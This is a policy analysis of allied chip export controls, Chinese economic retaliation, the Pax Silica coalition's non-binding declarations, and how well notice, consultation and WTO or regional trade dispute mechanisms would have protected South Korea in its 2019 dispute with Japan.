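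Chinese retaliation is probably a stronger deterrent than lost sales, because it can affect industries unrelated to chips. Allen and Goldston attribute South Korea's caution partly to fear of retaliation. When the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this". The Dutch and Japanese governments have both insisted that their controls do not single out China. Avoiding a named target makes the measures less provocative, but it also reflects legal tradition. German officials, for example, say they can target a particular country only through sanctions.

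Japan has since experienced how such retaliation works. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China answered with a series of economic measures:

- In June 2026, it banned exports of goods with possible military uses to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more under closer scrutiny, citing Japan's "re-militarization", according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).
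- In September, it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on chips, to pay deposits of up to 99.2%. An importer buying $1 million of the chemical might have to hand customs another $992,000. China called this a provisional measure against unfairly cheap imports, as reported by Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

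Neither measure was officially a response to chip controls. The deposits also hurt Chinese chipmakers, since Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need. Other governments can still see how much trouble China is prepared to cause a country that offends it.

Partners can also see how much help a country gets when China puts pressure on it. Tokyo expected stronger American support, but analysts thought Washington had held back, according to The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026). This gives partners another reason to distrust the United States. A government may worry less about Washington cutting off its chip supplies than about Washington asking it to restrict exports and then leaving it to face China alone. That worry combines distrust of a partner with fear of China, so the two explanations partly overlap.

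### Do companies remove American parts?

A company can reduce its exposure to American export rules by using fewer American parts. For example, if a $10 million machine contains $3 million of controlled American parts, replacing $600,000 of them would cut the American share from 30% to 24%, just below the usual de minimis threshold for China.

There is no clear public case of a toolmaker or chipmaker in a partner country replacing American technology to avoid US controls. One reason may be that partial replacement is often useless, because a single chip made with American equipment can be enough to bring a machine bound for China under US rules.

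Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have had little reason to stop using chips made with American equipment, because the December 2024 rules exempt their countries. If Washington withdrew the exemption, they would have a stronger motive, but finding enough chips made without any American equipment would take years. The best place to look might be China, which is trying to build its own supply chain for such chips.

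The best-documented change instead brings Samsung and SK Hynix closer to American suppliers. According to *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026), the companies are reportedly replacing some Chinese tools with South Korean, American and other equipment in case Washington tightens its controls. This seems to conflict with reports that both companies are testing Chinese tools, but they may want those tools for their plants in China while removing Chinese equipment elsewhere. Both moves prepare the companies for American decisions, but replacing Chinese tools helps the joint controls, while turning to them weakens the controls.

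Companies can also avoid a government's export controls by moving production abroad. After Japan's 2019 restrictions, Japanese companies made some of the controlled chemicals in South Korea, where Japan's export licences did not apply. Allen and Goldston treat this as a warning about controls on China. Japan has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so a Japanese toolmaker could in principle make a controlled machine in another country and sell it to China from there. The US rule, which partners resent, would help to close this gap.

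### Do governments hide their weaknesses?

A list of the inputs for which a country has only one supplier would help its partners plan joint stockpiles. They could also use it to decide where to apply pressure on that country. A cautious government might therefore leave the most sensitive entries out of any joint mapping of supply chains.

This argument is reasonable, but there is no public example of a government withholding data on its chip supplies from a partner for this reason. Such withholding would be hard to detect. Japan's refusal in 2019 to describe the "inappropriate incidents" behind its restrictions is weak evidence for the argument, because the missing information was about enforcement in South Korea rather than Japan's own chip supplies.

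Some information is public, such as the Bank of Korea's published warning about the country's dependence on the US-led supply chain. But a central bank's overview of exports reveals less than a list of which factory would run out of which chemical, and how soon. SK Hynix gives Washington something closer to that detail in its yearly equipment plans, but it does so to get a licence.

Secrecy would most damage the joint controls if it concealed dependence on China. Partners need to know which of them China could hurt so they can prepare help before they announce a new control. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* describes a German coatings company facing a shutdown without Chinese rare earths. China decides who gets export licences for many such materials, so it already has a good idea who depends on them. A government that hid this kind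 of weakness would mainly be hiding it from its partners.

### How China can use quarrels between partners

China's most practical opportunity is to keep buying from whichever partner has not yet matched the others' controls. Its equipment imports surged in 2023, without any Chinese diplomacy, because the other partners' controls came later than the American ones. Any dispute that added six months to the next negotiation would give Chinese factories another chance to stockpile.

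Beijing can also put pressure on one government at a time. The Netherlands was more exposed to this in 2023, when it relied on its own national control list. In September 2025 the European Commission added several kinds of lithography, etching and other chipmaking equipment to the EU's common control list, which applies in all 27 member states. China now has less reason to punish the Dutch alone for those restrictions. The sanctions swap that Tom's Hardware reports suggests a different approach, in which China offers relief from a shortage in exchange for an EU concession.

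People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet, quotes complaints from Jetten, Berendsen and the EU's trade commissioner to argue that Washington is "alienating its allies". The quotations are useful to Beijing because they come from governments that support controls. But the article doesn't mention that the Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports, or that its ministers object mainly to being told how much further to go.

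American coercion may also give China a better legal pretext for retaliation. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. A US rule imposed on ASML would fit that description much better than a Dutch export licence. China does not seem to object to extraterritorial rules on principle, since it has given itself similar powers over goods abroad. But if the Netherlands adopted a control by agreement, ASML would at least not face an American order that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

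The fear of coercion has not yet broken up the joint controls. The clearest relaxation in recent years was Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 to China, which no partner forced it to make.

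## What Pax Silica members have promised one another

Pax Silica's members have not promised to keep supplying one another, although the coalition would be an obvious place for such a promise. Its members signed a declaration in December 2025, and ten of them signed another in November 2026, but neither requires a member even to warn another before cutting off supplies.

### Who has signed what

According to ITIF (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Sources disagree on whether they signed on 11 or 12 December. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended the launch but joined later.

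In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, announced in January 2026 that Qatar and the Emirates had joined. India signed in February. Ten more members joined at a summit in June: the European Union, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan, and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. Taiwan's position is less clear. It attended the launch as a guest, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts it as part of the grouping.

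In June, 35 countries also signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which expresses a "common purpose" with the United States.

The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its ten signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. None of the governments that joined in June signed it that day, perhaps because the State Department held the signing at a "Founders Retreat" and invited only early members. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, lists only ten countries, but its text is dated 17 November, so it would not show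 later signatures.

The home countries of ASML and TSMC were therefore both missing from the original ten, although the declaration is about protecting AI supply chains.

### The December 2025 declaration

Most of the founding declaration describes what members believe, encourage or intend. Its closest thing to a promise of supply is the statement that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The members did not define a trusted partner or say who decides which partners qualify. A government could therefore justify cutting off a partner by saying that it no longer trusted that partner. Japan's trade ministry cited damaged trust when it restricted exports to South Korea in 2019.

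Members mention coercion once, when they call for "reducing coercive dependencies". They don't say who is doing the coercing, but the surrounding sentences suggest they mean someone outside the group. Members want to protect technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to act against the "non-market policies and practices of third countries". They make no promise to limit their own export restrictions, give notice of them, or share information.

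A milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* appears on a Lithuanian government website, without a date or a list of signatories. It refers to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies, and leaves out both "countries or entities of concern" and "third countries". The changes were probably meant to make it less provocative to China. Without "third countries", a member could use the text to complain about another member's trade practices, but replacing "coercive" removes the only mention of coercion.

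### The San Francisco Declaration

The November signatories were more specific about what they want to protect. According to a news agency report in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they defined two categories:

- **Sensitive technologies** include materials, components, software, know-how and manufacturing capabilities. They qualify if theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military advantage, "undue economic leverage" or another security risk.
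- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate supply chains.

The signatories also recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion. The reported wording does not exempt members, so South Korea could quote it if Japan repeated its 2019 restrictions. Japan could respond by quoting the signatories' call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies, since it described its export licences as such a policy.

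| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Address economic coercion, with no coercer named |
| Access to technology | "Endeavor" to provide it to trusted partners | Mutually beneficial access |
| Limits on members' export restrictions | None | None reported |
| Notice before a restriction | None | None reported |
| Sharing information | None | A common framework for identifying what needs protection |
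| Legally binding | No | No |

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the November text as political cooperation that creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Any concrete measure would need a later decision.

Some of the same governments have said more elsewhere. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, Japan and Britain, called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, according to San Diego Sun's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth*. South Korea supported the statement. The call was about energy and other commodities, so it probably would not cover photoresist or chipmaking machines. A similar call would be awkward for Pax Silica, whose members restrict exports to China, but they could have limited it to trade among themselves.

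China regards itself as the target, although neither the November declaration nor the milder December text names it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and warns that their companies will lose markets if China is excluded.

### The five working groups

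Helberg had said in January that the coalition would create working groups to draw on each partner's expertise. The November declaration proposes five, using "Super Intelligence" as its term for advanced AI:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of advanced AI in important industries;
- supply-chain cooperation, from raw materials to finished systems;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security;
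- the security and resilience of advanced AI.

Members would naturally discuss a shortage in the supply-chain group and might discuss export controls in the security group. But Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments. Nothing reported about the groups suggests that they have the power to hear one member's complaint against another.

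Regular meetings could still help. Talks between Japanese and Korean export-control officials had lapsed three years before the 2019 restrictions. If officials had met every few months, they could have dealt with suspicions about re-exported chemicals earlier, and Japan would then have had a weaker security case for acting when it did.

### The draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the American and Chinese groupings on AI. China had launched its grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a month earlier. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both.

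*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and did not name China. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Under the draft, membership could not coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", as quoted by Outlook Business. By ITIF's count, at least ten of the 35 had not signed the declaration, so the letter would have reminded them of a commitment they had not made.

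Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether any government received the letter.

The threat was exclusion from the coalition, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026). Members would also lose access to shared AI investment opportunities, according to Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026). There was no reported threat to withhold chips or machines.

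This loss is hard to value. In March the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, which would be $10 million each if 25 members shared it equally. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Private investment could be worth far more, but members might get some of it anyway.

No partner appears to have answered the draft publicly. China's organisation grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Most of that month had passed before the draft leaked, so the growth is not good evidence that governments defied Washington. Southeast Asian governments have long refused to pick sides, and China and the US are both pressing them to join their AI blocs. Dylan Loh, a foreign-policy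 scholar in Singapore, said that major powers had applied such pressure before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly" (NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026)).

If Washington had sent the letter as drafted, it would have been coercing Kazakhstan, because the letter explicitly made a membership Kazakhstan already had conditional on leaving China's organisation. The case is weaker for a country that had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, because it would have been refused membership rather than stripped of it. The unsent draft is evidence only of what officials were considering. But the leak may have made sending it unnecessary, since every government on the list could now read the threat in the news.

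A US official defended the idea by saying it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a rival one. That argument would be strong if members shared secrets that might reach Beijing, but it is less convincing for a declaration that commits them to so little.

### Does the loose structure help or hurt?

The main advantage of a non-binding declaration is speed, because governments can usually sign one without parliamentary ratification. Pax Silica went from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, and India signed sooner than expected, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026). Bean acknowledges criticism that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and lacking Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

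Pax Silica may also get officials used to working together. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy, expects in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* that members that have not traditionally worked closely together on AI will collaborate. An official who already knows a counterpart in another capital can ask about a delayed licence before ministers comment publicly.

The Cold War committee CoCom provides some support for this view, since it lasted more than 40 years without a treaty. But CoCom had weekly meetings, common lists and a veto for each member. Pax Silica has no comparable procedure, which is probably a bigger weakness than its lack of legal force.

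The main danger is that members become more dependent on one another. BowerGroupAsia expects short-to-medium-term dependencies to form among them as they move supply chains away from China. If a South Korean factory replaces a Chinese chemical with a Japanese one, Japan gains the leverage over South Korea that China loses. South Korea is still better off if Japan is much less likely to use that leverage, but it has reason to want more than a general declaration of trust.

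The United States also has more influence over the grouping than any other member. It convenes the meetings, and in August its officials drafted their own interpretation of what the other members had agreed to. When a commitment is vague, the member that can credibly threaten to exclude the others is most likely to decide what it means.

European members are in a weak position to object. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands each joined in June, while the European Commission signed separately for the EU. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", but membership did not exempt the Dutch from the MATCH Act.

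Founding members have similar worries. Chatham House's *Safeguarding the UK against economic coercion*, published in November 2026, looks for ways to reduce Britain's exposure to economic pressure as both the United States and China use it more. Britain had been in Pax Silica for almost a year by then.

Joining still makes sense for most partners, because it requires little of them and staying out would not make them less dependent on American technology. But they would be mistaken to treat membership as protection and put off finding a second supplier.

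### Would a shared map of weak points reassure members?

The November signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying technologies and infrastructure that need protection. A natural next step would be to jointly map which inputs each country depends on, who supplies them and what could replace them.

Such a map could reveal problems that no government can see alone. Suppose South Korea and Taiwan buy equal amounts of a photoresist from Japan, and each plans to use the same Belgian plant as a backup. If the plant could supply 60% of either one's needs, each government would expect to get that much. But if both lost their Japanese supply at once, they would get only 30% each. Comparing plans would reveal the shortfall while there was still time to build another plant.

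A coercer could also use the map to work out how much it can demand. Suppose a supplier country sells machines to a chipmaker that earns $10 billion a year with them. The country thinks the chipmaker is equally likely to earn $4 billion or $7 billion without them. The chipmaker would accept a demand costing up to $6 billion in the first case, but only $3 billion in the second.

| Invented figures, $ billion a year | Vulnerable chipmaker | Well-prepared chipmaker | Average gain for the coercer |
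|---|---|---|---|
| No map, demand 3 | Pays 3 | Pays 3 | 3 |
| No map, demand 6 | Pays 6 | Refuses and is cut off | 3 |
| Map, demand fitted to each | Pays 6 | Pays 3 | 4.5 |

The map raises the coercer's average gain by half. The well-prepared chipmaker keeps $7 billion in every row, so it loses nothing by sharing information, but the vulnerable chipmaker may have to pay twice as much. Governments with good alternatives therefore have a reason to share information, while the others have a reason to withhold it, although withholding it might also suggest weakness.

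In the example, a coercer that lacks the map and asks for too much ends up cutting off a chipmaker that refuses. Better information could therefore make cutoffs rarer, but demands on vulnerable partners harsher.

How much a map would add depends on what the supplying government already knows. Japan's trade ministry could learn from exporters and licence applications which Korean companies were buying photoresist. It would have found it harder to learn how many weeks of stock those companies held, or how quickly they could approve another supplier. A cautious government should keep those details to itself or report them only in broad ranges.

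Members can more safely share details of their dependence on China than of their dependence on one another, because a partner that does not control the Chinese supply cannot cut it off. They could start with China and share details of their mutual dependence later, perhaps through a neutral office that would keep them confidential. The December declaration creates no such office, and reports of the November declaration do not mention one.

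A US project in Panama raises the same problem with live data. In August the State Department invited bids for the "Silicon Highway", an AI system for checking cargo, with up to $50 million in funding. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments and speed up trusted ones. That could help catch smuggled chips, but it could also show anyone with access to the data which companies were buying what, and from whom.

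Bureaucracy Times notes that the project raises questions about who can access the data, how the AI's mistakes would be corrected, and how companies denied trusted status would be treated. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law. As of 17 November, the outlet could not verify that anyone had won the contract, so governments still had time to decide who could see the records before the system reached their ports.

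## Agreements on notice, consultation and dispute settlement

No Pax Silica text requires a member to warn another before cutting off supplies, but two founding members, Japan and South Korea, have a separate agreement that comes closer. Their trade ministries signed the Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement on 14 March 2026. It is an example of reassurance, a promise or procedure that makes a partner less afraid of losing its supplies.

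### What Japan and South Korea agreed in 2026

A fact sheet, METI's *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement*, lists four commitments that could matter in a dispute like the one in 2019:

- **Notice.** "If necessary", either ministry tells the other when it discovers signs of a potential disruption.
- **Emergency meetings.** During a disruption, either ministry can ask for a meeting, which takes place within five days unless there is a valid reason for delay.
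- **Restrictions.** Both ministries "will endeavor to minimize unnecessary restrictions or impediments to trade".
- **Consultation.** Either ministry can request talks about such a restriction and gets a reasonable opportunity to comment on it.

The fact sheet does not cover what happens if the talks fail. The Japanese version, METI's *日本・韓国サプライチェーン・パートナーシップ協力覚書* (2026), calls the document a memorandum of cooperation between "participants", a word governments usually choose when they do not intend to be legally bound.

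The ministries seem to have had in mind disruptions that neither of them causes. The help they offer includes introducing companies to each other and encouraging buyers to look for other suppliers. If this had applied in 2019, Japanese officials would have been helping Korean chipmakers replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride.

Korean newspapers described a stronger promise. According to Asia Economy's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue*, the two sides agreed to refrain from actions that could harm each other's supply chains, and to consult in advance if such actions were necessary. The Financial News' *Korea and Japan strengthen supply chain cooperation amid U.S.–Iran war* (2026) also reported an agreement to "refrain", but did not mention advance consultation. Advance consultation matters because Seoul cannot use the right to comment described in the Japanese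 fact sheet until it knows about a restriction.

The weaker version is probably right. *Korea Advances Energy Security Ties with Japan and U.S. at Inaugural IPEM* (Kendall, 2026) reprints the Korean ministry's own English statement, according to which the two countries "will endeavor to minimize unnecessary measures". This closely matches the Japanese wording.

An older memorandum may be more useful for export licences. Japanese and South Korean officials signed it in July 2023, and under it directors from the two ministries discuss export controls twice a year and meet "in a swift manner" when problems arise, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan sign agreement on export control policy cooperation* (2023). It puts talks that had lapsed before 2019 on a fixed schedule.

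### Use of the arrangement so far

Neither government appears to have requested an emergency meeting under the arrangement by early December 2026. According to The Financial News (2026), President Lee Jae-myung said in May that he and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had reviewed the arrangement's results. In September, security officials from both countries discussed chips and supply chains in Tokyo. Lee and Takaichi promised more cooperation when they met in November, but South Korea's presidential office named no projects or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea and Japan Agree to Deepen Energy and Supply-Chain Ties* (2026).

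The most concrete follow-up is about energy. In METI's *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026), issued in May, the two ministries listed oil swaps, mutual supply in a crisis and "refraining from imposing unnecessary export restrictions". "Refraining" is stronger than "endeavor to minimize", but the ministries promised only to "jointly explore" these actions, and only for crude oil and petroleum products, not chip materials. They also planned to improve their crisis response for supply chains in unnamed "key sectors".

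Participants at an April 2026 seminar thought the arrangement's practical value would depend largely on trust between individual firms, according to *日韓における新たな経済通商協力の可能性と課題* (深川, 2026), a summary written for a Japanese business federation's research institute. That is plausible for sharing information about shortages, but a Japanese supplier that trusts Samsung completely still needs METI's permission to export.

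### How it compares with the Indo-Pacific agreement

深川 traces the arrangement's structure to an earlier supply-chain agreement under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a US-led group of 14 countries. That agreement has been in force since February 2024 and covers the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) publishes the text as the *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience*.

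| | Japan–Korea arrangement, as summarised by METI | IPEF agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary restrictions | Will "endeavor to minimize" them | "Is committed to minimizing" them |
| Right to comment | On restrictions affecting supply chains | On proposed national regulations, "to the extent practicable" |
| Emergency meeting | Within 5 days of a request | Should take place within 15 days |
| Who decides that there is a disruption | Not stated | The affected country |
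| Formal talks about a complaint | No time limit stated | Start within 60 days of a written reply |
| Remedy if talks fail | None stated | None |

The IPEF agreement is slower than the Japan–Korea arrangement but clearer about when a country can use it. A government that merely expects an imminent disruption can call an emergency meeting, and it decides for itself what counts as such a disruption. Under the Japan–Korea arrangement, by contrast, Tokyo could argue that a new licence requirement had not disrupted anything yet. A formal complaint under the IPEF agreement also goes to all the other members, so a government cannot pressure a partner without the rest hearing about it.

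The agreement's promises are weak. It mostly uses "shall" for procedures, such as naming officials and submitting lists of critical goods. For conduct, it says members "intend" to do things or are "committed" to them. The day after the text came out, IELP Blog's *The IPEF Supply Chain Agreement* (2023), a trade-law commentary, noted how many of these statements of intention the agreement contained.

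The agreement also has a broad security exception, Article 15, which lets a member apply any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Since the member applying the measure decides whether it is necessary, another member can hardly prove that the measure breaches the agreement.

The agreement was in force in August 2025, when the US Commerce Department withdrew the standing authorisations for the Korean chipmakers' plants in China without inviting comment first. South Korea could have objected to the lack of advance comment, but Washington could have replied that it was not "practicable" or that the matter concerned US security. Even a successful complaint would have led only to talks.

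Members can begin leaving the agreement from February 2027, on six months' notice.

### The WTO's ban on export restrictions

A trade treaty with a tribunal would let South Korea ask outsiders to rule that Japan must change its policy. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, bans export restrictions other than taxes and duties, including restrictions imposed through licences.

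In 1988, a GATT panel applied this rule to Japanese chips. Japan had been monitoring export prices under a deal with the United States, and some export licences took up to three months. The European Community complained, and the panel found that delays of that length were illegal restrictions. METI's delays on hydrogen fluoride in 2019 were similar or longer, so South Korea would have had a good case on that chemical and a weaker one on fluorinated polyimide, which METI licensed much faster.

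The harder issue is security. GATT's exception also uses the words "which it considers necessary", but unlike Article 15 of the IPEF agreement it applies only in listed circumstances. These include supplying a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations". WTO panels have interpreted the exception in several disputes:

- **Russia and Ukraine, 2019.** A panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed, and that political or economic differences alone were not one. A government must also explain what security interest is at stake, and its measure must be plausibly connected to that interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine qualified.
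- **Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 2020.** A panel accepted that the break in relations between the two countries was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.
- **United States, 2022.** Panels rejected the security defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington maintains that only the government using the exception can judge its own security, and it appealed.

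On this reading, a dispute over forced labour would not have been an emergency. Japan could have argued that the three materials might reach a weapons maker, but it would then have had to explain the "inappropriate incidents" it refused to describe, including how they related to photoresist.

South Korea took Japan to the WTO but never got a ruling. It filed a complaint in September 2019 and suspended it that November, when the two governments agreed to resume their export-control talks. In June 2020 it asked for a panel. Japan blocked the first request, according to Cho's *Decision on Establishing Panel for Japan's Export Restrictions at WTO Next Month*, but the rules do not allow a second refusal. Asia Economy's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO* reports that WTO members set up the panel on 29 July 2020.

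The Associated Press reported that South Korea called the restrictions "politically-motivated", while Japan said it granted licences once it had confirmed that the goods were for civil use. The governments suspended the case in March 2023 as they began talks on lifting the restrictions, and South Korea withdrew it later that month.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A WTO ruling takes effect only when the members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so the body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. The United States did this with the 2022 rulings on its tariffs.

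Some WTO members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators under an existing WTO rule on arbitration (Okim and Akpamgbo, *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, 2025). A ministerial statement of 28 March 2026 lists 34 participants, counting the European Union as one (WTO, *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*, 2026). They include Japan, Britain, Australia, Singapore and China, but not the United States, South Korea or Taiwan.

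Japan joined in 2023, and an analyst told the Oman Observer that this might put more pressure on South Korea to join. Because South Korea has stayed out, either country could still block a ruling in favour of the other, unless they agreed to arbitrate that case. Joining would be an easy way for Seoul to get more protection from Japan, but it would also have to accept defeats that it can now block.

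### Regional trade treaties

Japan and South Korea have no bilateral trade agreement, but since early 2022 both have belonged to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which also includes China, Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asian countries. RCEP repeats the WTO's ban on export restrictions, and its panels' decisions are final. Its security exception lists particular circumstances, as GATT's does, but adds the protection of critical infrastructure and "national emergency". A government could more easily fit a chip dispute under the exception with these additions, although a panel could still ask whether the facts supported that claim.

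Japan also belongs to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has 12 members and generally stricter trade rules than RCEP. Several Japanese researchers want South Korea to join. *日韓経済協力の新たな方向性* (早川, 2026), published by a Japanese government-affiliated institute, argues that the two countries need institutions that keep economic ties working when political relations worsen. On this view, a quarrel between them would be less likely to damage rules shared with Australia, Canada and others than a bilateral agreement.

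The CPTPP's security exception weakens this argument. Its wording is almost identical to that of Article 15 of the IPEF agreement, and it doesn't list the circumstances in which a member can invoke it. If South Korea had been a member in 2019, Japan could have said that it considered the licences necessary for its security, and a panel would have had little to examine. The WTO and RCEP texts are better for the target in a dispute over export controls. The CPTPP might still discourage such a dispute, since a government that misused the exception would annoy ten other members.

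South Korea is unlikely to join the CPTPP soon in any case. On 8 October 2026, President Lee ordered the government not to apply this year, to allow more talks with farmers and fishermen (The Korea Times, *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year*, 2026). Later that month he called membership "unavoidable" in the long run but did not expect to complete negotiations before his term ends in June 2030 (Korea Pro, *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable but says deal won’t come*, 2026).

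The economic case for South Korea joining the CPTPP looks strong overall. Yi (2026), in *Korea unlikely to join CPTPP by 2030*, reports a government projection that farming, fisheries and forestry would together lose about 850 billion won a year over the first 15 years, while manufacturing-related output would rise by at least 6.3 trillion won. But those who would lose are well organised, and their protests had already delayed an application.

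Every existing member must approve a new member, so if South Korea applied, Japan could also withhold its approval until the negotiations were over.

The table shows which partners each instrument covers.

| | United States | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Japan–Korea arrangement | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IPEF supply-chain agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
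| WTO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interim appeal arrangement | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, through the EU |
| RCEP | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CPTPP | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Agreements on notice, consultation and dispute settlement give the least coverage to the partners that have faced the most pressure. The Netherlands would need the EU to challenge American restrictions on ASML at the WTO, where the United States could stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Its other option is the EU's anti-coercion law, which relies on retaliation rather than a tribunal.

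### July 2019, day by day

To judge how much these instruments would have helped South Korea, suppose that all of them had been in force in 2019, with South Korea as a party to each. Suppose also that South Korea had sent every possible request on 1 July, the day METI announced the licences, and that Japan had used all the time the rules allowed.

| Date | What happened in 2019 | What South Korea could have demanded |
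|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | METI prepared the new licence rule | Advance talks, but only if the Korean newspapers' version of the 2026 arrangement is right |
| 1 July | METI announced the rule | Talks under every instrument |
| 4 July | The rule took effect | Nothing was due yet |
| 6 July | | An emergency meeting under the 2026 arrangement |
| 12 July | METI received Korean officials, but called it a briefing and not a consultation | |
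| 16 July | | An emergency meeting of IPEF members |
| 18 July | Japan's deadline for arbitration on forced labour passed | |
| 24 July | METI's public comment period on South Korea's trusted status ended | A chance to comment under the IPEF agreement, which South Korea had anyway |
| 31 July | | The start of formal talks under the WTO, RCEP and CPTPP |
| 2 August | Japan decided to remove South Korea from the trusted list | |
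| 28 August | The removal took effect | |
| 30 August | | A panel under the WTO, RCEP or CPTPP |
| About April 2020 | | A final ruling under RCEP or CPTPP |
| About July 2020 | | A WTO panel ruling |
| About October 2020 | | A decision on appeal from the WTO's interim arbitrators |

The 2026 arrangement probably does not require advance talks, the only step that would have been due before the licences took effect. The meeting due within five days could have come two days after that. This would still have been an improvement, because South Korea waited until 12 July for a meeting that Japan refused to treat as a negotiation.

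At a meeting on 6 July, Korean officials could have asked why METI had acted and offered records of where the hydrogen fluoride had gone. If METI was mainly worried about chemicals reaching China without permission, the two sides might have agreed on inspections and shortened the longest licence delays. If METI was mainly trying to influence the forced-labour dispute, the officials at the meeting would have had no authority to settle it. Japan could also have said that no disruption had occurred, since it had not refused any licences.

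South Korea might have got more from the IPEF meeting on 16 July, because the United States would have attended it two days before Japan's arbitration deadline. But the US government already knew about the dispute and was declining to mediate.

None of these meetings provides a remedy. A panel could have told Japan to make its licensing comply with the rules. If Japan had not, South Korea could have sought compensation or raised tariffs on Japanese goods to a level matching the damage. It would have had to choose those goods carefully, since a tariff on Japanese chemicals or machines would have hurt Samsung. Neither the WTO nor the regional treaties would normally have compensated Korean companies for losses before the ruling.

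The loser also gets time to comply. The usual WTO guideline is up to 15 months, so Japan could have kept its restrictions until about January 2022 without facing retaliation. That is still more than a year before it lifted the licence rule. But WTO panels often overrun. The panel in the Russia-Ukraine dispute took about two years, and those in the American steel tariff cases took four.

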